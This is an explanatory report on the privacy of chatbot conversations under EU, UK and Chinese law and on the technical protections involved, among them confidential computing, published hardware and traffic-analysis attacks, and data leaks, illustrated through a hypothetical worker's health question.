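Health data have stronger protection. A company may not process them unless an exception applies, and for a chatbot the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that even the details of an online pharmacy order for non-prescription medicine can count as health data, so what the worker wrote about numb fingers very probably would too.

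This creates a problem for chatbot companies, because a contract isn't one of the exceptions for health data. Strictly, OpenAI may need the worker's explicit consent just to answer her, and accepting general terms of use is unlikely to count as that. Training is even harder to justify. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that any very large collection of data will include some sensitive information, so a strict reading would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

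The worker would also have several rights she could use herself:

- **Access.** She can ask for a copy of her data, including saved memories, and OpenAI normally has a month to respond. If it has already de-identified a copy and can't tell that it is hers, it may not have to find it unless she supplies details that identify it.
- **Erasure.** She can have her chats erased in many circumstances, but not if OpenAI needs them for a legal claim. The 2025 US order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations expressly included data that privacy laws would otherwise have required the company to delete.
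- **Objection.** She can object to training that relies on legitimate interests, and OpenAI must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It must always stop using her data for direct marketing if she objects.

Americans can turn off training in ChatGPT too, but OpenAI could withdraw that setting. It couldn't withdraw a European's right to object.

These rights are difficult to apply to a finished model. According to the European Data Protection Board, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if its developer can show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. If OpenAI couldn't show this, the worker could argue that her right to erasure covers the model as well as the chat log. But a company would probably filter the model's output, which hides the information without removing it, rather than retrain the model. Regulators could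 order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully, though that would be an extreme step.

The worker's supervisor also has rights, since her chat contains information about him. He is unlikely to use them because he doesn't know the chat exists.

### Does EU law treat a chat as a private communication?

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It bars the worker's phone company from reading her chat as it travels to OpenAI, but it probably doesn't bind OpenAI itself.

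The directive covers services that let people communicate with each other. The EU definition, quoted by Zwenneblog (2024), refers to an exchange "between a finite number of persons" who determine its recipients. The worker could argue that a company counts as a person, since the law's introductory text includes messages between a person and a company. But the same text excludes websites and exchanges between machines. She also doesn't choose a recipient as she would when sending an email.

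Email wasn't always covered. In 2019, the Court of Justice held that Gmail was not an electronic communications service under the definition then in force, but a newer telecoms law has since widened that definition. EDRi's *Europe’s cookie law is really a law about surveillance* explains that the same message can still receive different protection depending on how the law classifies the company carrying it. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2017 and abandoned the proposal in 2025.

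This resembles the US dispute over the Stored Communications Act, but the answer matters less in Europe because the GDPR protects the worker's chat either way.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the EU's AI Act has since become law. The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

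The Commission wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, under certain conditions, and to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, data without direct identifiers would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the person. A contractor who rated the worker's chat without seeing her name might then have fallen outside the GDPR.

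The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have disagreed about the AI clause. A May draft deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the position they adopted on October 21 includes a version of it and keeps the current definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it must then agree on a text with the Council.

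The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the clause "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could assume their interests outweigh users' rights whenever they use data "in the context of AI", including old chats and data about people who have never used their services. Irish ministers, who led the negotiations, say the package would cut businesses' costs while keeping high privacy standards. noyb replies that US companies would benefit most because they already have the data.

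The immediate change for the worker would be smaller than noyb's language suggests. OpenAI already trains on her chats without asking her first, and she could still object. But if noyb has read the clause correctly, she would lose her best legal argument, that her interest in keeping a chat about her health private outweighs OpenAI's interest in training on it.

The proposals would also relax the ban on processing health data for AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's version adds safeguards for using sensitive data in training. The case for an exception is strongest when a company collects such data by accident from public websites, and weaker for chatbot conversations, because providers know that many users ask about their health.

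### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to act against ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes.

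In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and hadn't told users enough about what it did with their data (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024)). The Garante also criticized OpenAI for failing to report the bug and for having no age checks. It ordered the company to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

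A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU normally answers to the regulator in the country where that office is located. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognized it as OpenAI's EU base in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations, but the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because it hadn't yet made a final decision, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

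The ruling prevents several countries from punishing a company for the same conduct. But it also lets a company under investigation move its case by opening an office elsewhere. The Irish regulator can still take up the allegations.

Critics doubt that the Irish regulator will act quickly. In September 2026, a regulator fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating back as far as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) quotes noyb as saying that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies. That figure is a little unfair, since companies had appealed against billions of euros in fines. On December 4, the Irish regulator said it had been discussing AI agents and model training with several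 global technology companies (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)).

### Decisions on DeepSeek and other chatbots

The Rome ruling doesn't help companies without an EU base, because any national regulator may be able to act against them. Several have done so:

| Date | Regulator | Chatbot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek | Order to stop processing Italian users' data |
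| May 2025 | Italy | Replika | €5 million fine |
| June 2025 | Berlin | DeepSeek | Report to Apple and Google that the app was illegal |
| July 2026 | Italy | Character.AI | €158,000 fine |

DeepSeek had told the Garante that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The Garante disagreed because Italians were using the service. Berlin's regulator objected to DeepSeek transferring users' data to China, saying the company hadn't shown that the data would have protection there equivalent to the EU's. The regulator asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app, which was easier than enforcing an order in China.

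Character.AI was fined for giving users inadequate information, protecting minors poorly, and delays in assessing risks and appointing an EU representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a large provider. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record after the Rome ruling as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This count leaves out Replika, but regulators have indeed achieved little against the largest companies.

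Regulators outside the EU have reached similar conclusions. South Korean regulators found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the beginning.

### How European police obtain chats

European courts have no equivalent of the US third-party doctrine. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovenia because its police had identified an internet user from his IP address without a court order. US police can often get the same information with a subpoena.

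Each country has its own rules for searches and demands for evidence. Police who wanted data from a company in another country traditionally had to ask the authorities there for help. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which became applicable on August 18, 2026 in every member state except Denmark, lets them go to the company directly. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* describes two kinds of order. A production order gives the company 10 days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order makes it keep data for up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* (2026).

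A prosecutor can demand a user's name and other subscriber data. A judge must issue or approve any order for the content of messages, and the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must also be necessary and proportionate, whereas a US warrant requires probable cause. The authorities must normally tell the user about a production order, though they can delay this. US authorities don't have to notify the user of a warrant under the Stored Communications Act.

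Suppose French police suspected the worker of threatening her supervisor and wanted her ChatGPT history from OpenAI's Irish company. They would need a French judge's approval, but Irish authorities normally wouldn't review the order if both the crime and the suspect were in France. The regulation covers only data already stored when the order arrives, according to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*, so the police could get only what OpenAI still had.

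The regulation may not cover ChatGPT. It applies to communication services, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component". OpenAI could argue that people use ChatGPT to get answers, not to store them. A prosecutor could point to the chat history, which users can search and return to for years. The dispute would resemble the US one over whether ChatGPT is a remote computing service.

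If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally bars US companies from giving the content of conversations directly to foreign governments, except in an emergency or under a special agreement with the US. The EU and the US have been negotiating such an agreement since 2019. Without it, European police may have to ask the US Justice Department to obtain a warrant from a US judge. A White House review panel found in 2013 that such requests took about 10 months on average. US companies can give foreign police metadata more freely, because the Act bans voluntary disclosure of metadata only to US authorities.

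Companies also apply their own rules. Google says it discloses data to foreign authorities only if the request is consistent with US law, the law of the requesting country, international norms and its own policies. If courts decided that the Stored Communications Act didn't cover chatbots, a company's policy might be the main obstacle to a direct request from abroad.

### The UK and China

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, though it loosened some of the rules in 2025. Its regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap in 2023 over the My AI chatbot, but closed the case the next year after Snap improved its risk assessment.

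British authorities can get chats from US companies more easily than EU authorities can. Since October 2022, an agreement with the US has let them send orders for content directly to US providers in serious criminal cases, as long as the orders don't target Americans or people in the US. British police can also require a suspect to reveal a password or encryption key, and refusing can be a crime.

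China's privacy law gives users rights to access and delete their data, similar to those in the GDPR. Its 2023 rules on generative AI also bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally sharing users' input. But the same rules require providers to report people who use their services for illegal activities, which in China can include political speech. Other laws require companies to assist the police and intelligence services, and a company has little prospect of getting an independent court to block their demands.

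DeepSeek stores chats in China, where the law forbids companies to give locally stored data to foreign police without the Chinese government's approval. If the worker used DeepSeek, French police would therefore struggle to get her chats, but the Chinese authorities wouldn't face that obstacle.

### What living in Europe changes

The practical effect of European law is clearest in advertising. When Meta started using AI chats to choose ads, it left out the EU and the UK. OpenAI brought ads to free ChatGPT users in 31 European countries in August 2026, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT Ads arriva in Europa* (2026). But its EU policy requires explicit consent before it can target the ads, according to Engage's *ChatGPT lancia l'adv nel Regno Unito e definisce la policy pubblicitaria* (2026). In the US, users have to change their settings if they don't want personalized ads.

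Europeans can also sue for compensation under the GDPR, including for distress, whereas few American privacy statutes give users a practical way to sue. An employer in Lyon would find it harder to get the worker's chats in a lawsuit, since most courts in continental Europe don't allow discovery as broad as in the US.

The GDPR does much less to keep chats from governments. It lets companies comply with lawful demands from European police. It restricts transfers of data to foreign authorities, but US law can require a US company to produce data it controls even if the data is stored in Europe. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the US, who are also the intended targets of Section 702 surveillance. The US has set up a process for Europeans to complain about such surveillance, and the EU's General Court found that process adequate in September 2025. Even so, the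 worker would have less protection from US intelligence agencies if she were a European in Lyon than she has as an American at home.

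## Which technical protections exist, and where do they fail?

Ordinary encryption keeps strangers out of a chat, but the provider can still read it. Confidential computing, which runs the model inside protected hardware, is the most practical way to keep the provider out too, though researchers found several ways around its protections in 2025 and 2026. A model on the user's own device avoids the provider but is usually less capable. Many of the largest known leaks had simpler causes, such as public links, open databases and browser extensions.

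### What ordinary encryption leaves open

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* distinguishes data in transit, at rest and in use. TLS protects the warehouse worker's question in transit, and disk encryption protects it at rest, which helps if someone steals a drive from the data center. But the provider's systems hold the key and decrypt the chat whenever she scrolls back through her history, a reviewer opens it or a court demands it. A hacker who steals an employee's password may get the readable text the same way.

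End-to-end encryption avoids this for messages and stored files, because the company handling them never needs to read them. When a WhatsApp user turns on encrypted backups, for example, the phone encrypts the backup before uploading it to Apple's or Google's cloud. If the user protects it with a password, the key is stored in a vault of tamper-resistant machines, which release it only if someone enters the right password and lock it after too many wrong guesses. Meta says it can't open the vault. According to Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026), Cloudflare keeps an audit log for the system, and Meta will publish evidence that it has set up each new group of machines securely.

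The vault only has to check a password and return a key, but a model has to compute on the words. A chatbot company could still encrypt old chats with a key that only the user holds, and decrypt them only while the model is answering. A hacker who copied the company's database then couldn't read them.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes one such system in detail. Meta built it for features such as summarizing unread messages, and now also uses it for Incognito Chat. If the worker asked about her fingers there, the system would work roughly like this:

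1. Meta's server runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the larger one. An AMD processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server never receives. The NVIDIA chip that does most of the model's calculations has its own protections.
2. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs it with a key unique to that chip. This is called attestation. The worker's phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that Cloudflare has recorded the fingerprint in a log. If Meta had secretly added code to save her chats, the fingerprint would change and her phone should refuse to connect.
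3. The protected machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and ties the public one to the signed report. Her phone then agrees on a session key with that machine alone, and only afterwards sends her question. In some other systems, the user's device encrypts the data in advance and releases the key at this point.
4. The model answers, and the machine discards the text. It has no storage for chats, so her phone has to send the earlier conversation again with each new question.

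Another company relays the connection so that Meta doesn't see the user's IP address. This makes it hard for someone at Meta to direct a particular user to a rigged server.

Attestation describes a machine only at the time of the check. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that nobody can recall data already released if the machine is later found to have changed. The protection also covers memory but not disks, so it matters that Meta's machines don't store chats.

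Confidential computing is fast enough for everyday use. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip and found that it slowed typical language model requests by less than 7% and barely slowed large models.

### Apple, Google, Meta and Confer

| System | What people use it for | Protected hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | Apple's chips, and now NVIDIA, Intel and Google hardware in Google's cloud | All the software that runs on the servers |
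| Google's Private AI Compute | AI features on Pixel phones | Google's own AI chips and AMD-based processors | Google's technical brief and an outside security review |
| Meta's Private Processing | AI features and Incognito Chat in WhatsApp | AMD processors and NVIDIA chips | Program code, for eligible researchers, but not the models or their hidden instructions |
| Confer | A general chatbot | A protected area on a server | Source code on GitHub |

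Apple has the strictest published requirements, which apply to its Private Cloud Compute system. Its servers must keep nothing from a request after answering it, give no staff special access and make it impractical to target one user. Technical controls must enforce these requirements, and outsiders must be able to check them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* reports that the company has extended the system to Google's data centers, where it will run the most demanding requests. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. Apple phased in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users in Google's cloud didn't have all of them.

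Google built Private AI Compute partly because some of the Pixel 10's AI models are too large to run on the phone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD-based hardware encrypts the system's memory and isolates it from the host computer. Google describes the protection on its own AI chips as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, the technical name for the protected area). But Google also designs those chips, runs the data centers and writes the models, so few independent companies help protect the data from Google itself. Apple tries to avoid this problem in Google's cloud by having at least two unrelated manufacturers vouch for any component that could expose users' data.

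Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, is the closest of the four to a private version of ChatGPT. According to heise online's article *Confer*, the user's device encrypts requests and Confer can't read the chats. heise online couldn't establish which model Confer uses and assumed it was one anyone can download. Confer's answers may therefore be weaker than those of the leading commercial models.

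Apple lets outsiders check the most. A company that advertises "confidential computing" is not necessarily promising that it can't read users' chats. Anthropic notes in a paper on designing such systems that they can protect users' data, the model, or both, so a provider could use the technology to stop a cloud company from stealing its model and still read every conversation.

### What users still have to trust

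Users of Private Processing have to trust AMD and NVIDIA, since Meta doesn't try to defend against a chipmaker that helps an attacker. They also depend on the physical security of Meta's data centers. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the links between H100s that work together. Meta considers both hard to tap because they carry data so fast.

Users also have to trust WhatsApp itself, because Meta writes the app that checks the server's fingerprint. Meta could release an update that skips the check or sends a copy of the chat elsewhere. Researchers can examine the app, so Meta would risk being caught, but few users would notice the change on their own.

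Web searches leave the protected area by design. When the model looks up current information, it sends the search in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and allows up to five searches per question, each limited to 100 characters. That is still long enough to include sensitive details, such as "numb fingers right hand warehouse worker refused light duty". Users can turn web search off, and can see afterwards what the model searched for.

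The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most important ones. The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have added code that recorded every message without changing the fingerprint. The signed report also contained nothing to show that it was new, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have reused its report indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

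Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave reasons for each. None of the problems was a basic flaw in the idea, which is encouraging, but the audit also shows that a correct design on paper isn't enough. One of the serious findings was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from its source to confirm that it matched the fingerprint. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

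### The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also attacked the chips. TEE.fail, revealed in October 2025, uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and could extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers also used the keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection.

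The attacker needs physical access to the server. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections, according to SecurityWeek, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that AMD doesn't plan a fix. This is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers but less reassuring for a chatbot user, because the company she wants to keep out may own the data center and so have that access.

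Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, uses only software. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious cloud company could use it to read and change the memory of AMD's protected machines and forge their attestation reports, Tom's Hardware reported. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for its processors, some dating from November 2025. A fix helps only if the cloud company installs it, so the user's app also has to reject servers with old firmware. WhatsApp does this, but the audit found that it originally accepted whatever firmware version the server reported.

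*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a third attack, which targets users' prompts directly. The attacker controls the server around a machine protected by Intel's technology and can't read the encrypted memory, but can observe which parts of it a program uses. Before a model processes a prompt, a small program looks up each word or part of a word in a table, and the attacker can work out the text from the pattern of lookups. The researchers notified Intel and other companies, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in November 2025.

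Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) had already listed this kind of leak among the 28 problems it found in Meta's system, but only as "informational", the lowest rating. Meta uses AMD chips, which *TDXRay* didn't test. In its statement on *TDXRay*, AMD says the techniques are known and outside its threat model, and leaves it to software developers to guard against them. Developers can do this by making the lookups follow the same pattern whatever the user wrote. Hornetz and colleagues built this protection for one of Meta's Llama models and found the delay it added acceptable.

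Apple now uses Intel's technology in Google's cloud, but says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks of this kind. That is the right approach after a year in which attacks reached all three chipmakers' protections. Even an imperfect system makes reading chats much harder, because an employee who could once open a conversation with a few clicks would have to break into a server unnoticed.

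### Models on the user's own device

If the worker ran a model on her own phone or laptop, her question wouldn't have to go to a provider. Apple points out that users control their own devices and that Apple keeps no special access to them.

The main limit on running a model on your own device is memory. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Compressed to half a byte each, 8 billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. A trillion parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes, far more memory than any phone or ordinary laptop has. Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

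A small model could probably explain common causes of numb fingers and help the worker write to her supervisor. It would be more likely than a larger one to miss an unusual diagnosis or get a point of employment law wrong. Running it locally wouldn't protect a saved chat from police with a warrant for her phone or from her employer's lawyers in discovery.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. The question is never readable on the server, so nobody has to trust the server's hardware. A related method splits the data among several servers so that none of them can read it unless their operators collude.

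Both are still much too slow for an ordinary chatbot. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, May 2025) says that existing privacy techniques either made answers worse or were "several orders of magnitude slower". PUMA, a system that Ye Dong and colleagues described in 2023, split the work among three servers and took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take about 11 hours. Later systems are faster, but the leading models are also far larger.

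### Removing names and hiding the sender

The worker could leave out her employer's name and call her supervisor "my boss", or use software that removes such details before the text leaves her computer. This takes almost no effort and works with any chatbot. It is safer than letting the provider remove the details later, because the provider never receives the original text.

But a model needs the details that make her story recognizable, such as which fingers are numb and what work she does. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that even when people don't name themselves, language models can guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from their Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Running the posts through anonymization software first didn't reliably prevent this. Newer models are probably better at guessing.

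A proxy service hides who sent a message. For example, DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai forwards prompts to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic without the user's internet address. DuckDuckGo says these companies have agreed not to train on the prompts and to delete them within 30 days, with some exceptions. If police asked OpenAI for a Duck.ai user's chats, OpenAI would have no account in that user's name to search.

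DuckDuckGo's proxy doesn't hide what a user writes, and she has to trust DuckDuckGo as well as the model's provider. If she pastes in a letter with her name on it, the proxy is of little use. Removing names and using a proxy therefore work best together.

### Shared links in search results

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link. In 2025, it also offered a checkbox to make the shared chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. Some users evidently didn't realize what this meant. In July, the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some about mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within days and asked search engines to take down the results.

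The next month, *Forbes* reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. When users pressed a share button, xAI published their chats, without a clear warning, on pages that search engines could read.

A company can keep shared conversations out of search results by telling search engines not to list the pages and by making links expire. Users can also delete their links. None of these steps removes copies that someone has already saved, and researchers and archives had collected many of the shared ChatGPT conversations before they disappeared from Google.

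### Exposed databases

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz couldn't establish whether anyone else had found it earlier.

In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. The app's developer, Codeway, had set its database's access rules incorrectly and fixed them after the researcher reported the problem. The big AI companies' own security could not protect these messages because the app kept a separate copy.

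Correct access rules and regular outside testing prevent most such leaks. Storing less data, as with zero data retention, helps even if those measures fail, because an open database can't expose chats the company has already deleted.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension can read a web page after the browser has decrypted it, so neither TLS nor confidential computing prevents an extension from reading a chat. In December 2025, the security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promised privacy, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions from the same publisher had more than 8 million users.

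The publisher had added the feature in an update that July. Browsers install updates automatically, so the extension began collecting chats from people who had chosen it to hide their location. It did this even when the VPN was switched off, and the publisher's privacy policy allowed the data to be shared with an affiliated data broker.

Removing a browser extension that collects chatbot conversations stops the collection but doesn't retrieve what it has already sent. App stores could help by checking updates as carefully as new extensions. A worker could avoid the problem by using the chatbot's own app or a browser without extensions.

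### Employers' monitoring

An employer may be able to read a chat on a work computer even if the worker uses her personal account. Many companies install their own security certificate on staff computers. This lets a company server decrypt web traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on, while the browser still shows a padlock. Other monitoring software records what appears on the screen or what employees type.

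Nobody has a reliable count of how many workers' chats employers collect this way. Employers can have legitimate reasons to monitor chats, such as stopping staff from pasting customers' records into a chatbot, and in the US this monitoring is often lawful if they have told employees. The worker can avoid it by using her own phone and account. Connecting her phone to the company's Wi-Fi is less risky than using the company's computer, because the phone won't normally accept the company's certificate unless someone installs it. But the company could still see that she was connecting to ChatGPT.

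### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone watching the network might also learn what a conversation is about. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. TLS hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these sizes and timings reveal the topic.

The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent these to 28 models and trained software to recognize the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, the software could have identified a fifth of those conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms.

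The estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier. The attacker also has to choose a subject in advance and train software to detect it. But a government looking for people who ask about a banned political movement could do that, and might be satisfied with finding one in five of them.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defenses in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others refused or didn't answer. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

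OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to each piece of a reply to disguise the piece's length. When the researchers tried this on one model, the attack's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. They thought this was probably enough to make the attack impractical for now. Sending several words at once also helps, but it makes the reply appear less smoothly. The researchers also tried adding fake pieces, which doubled or tripled the traffic.

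Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues reported a similar leak in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). Their software sorted encrypted conversations into six categories, such as programming and mathematics, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. They used 60 prompts and open models on their own server, so the result doesn't show whether the companies' repairs work. The categories are also broad, and learning that someone asked about programming rather than mathematics is much less intrusive than learning that they have numb fingers.

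### What a provider can't detect if it can't read

A provider that can't read chats has fewer ways to detect abuse. Under Private Processing, software inside the protected machine can still classify a request, and the model can refuse it. But Meta designed the system so that the company can't learn the result, even from the amount of traffic between the programs. Meta's reviewers would not have seen messages like those that led to the Florida arrest.

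eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinize an AI system if even its owner can't see what users asked. Private messaging raises the same problem, but there the recipient can report a threat to WhatsApp or the police. In a conversation with a chatbot, the only person who could report it is the user. A machine that forgets each request also can't notice someone trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden question, which was Anthropic's reason for ending zero data retention on its most capable models.

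This loss matters less for a small model that answers health questions than for one that could help plan a cyberattack. A company could offer chats it cannot read only with models that can do limited harm, or make the private version refuse more requests. It could also test the model thoroughly before release and study conversations that users choose to report.

Another compromise would let software inside the protected machine send the most serious cases to human reviewers. Outsiders could check the published code to see what triggers a review, and everyone else's chats would stay unreadable. But the software would make mistakes, and a company or government could later widen the list of triggers. If the worker wrote that she could kill her supervisor, a false alarm might expose the whole conversation, including what she had said about her hand.
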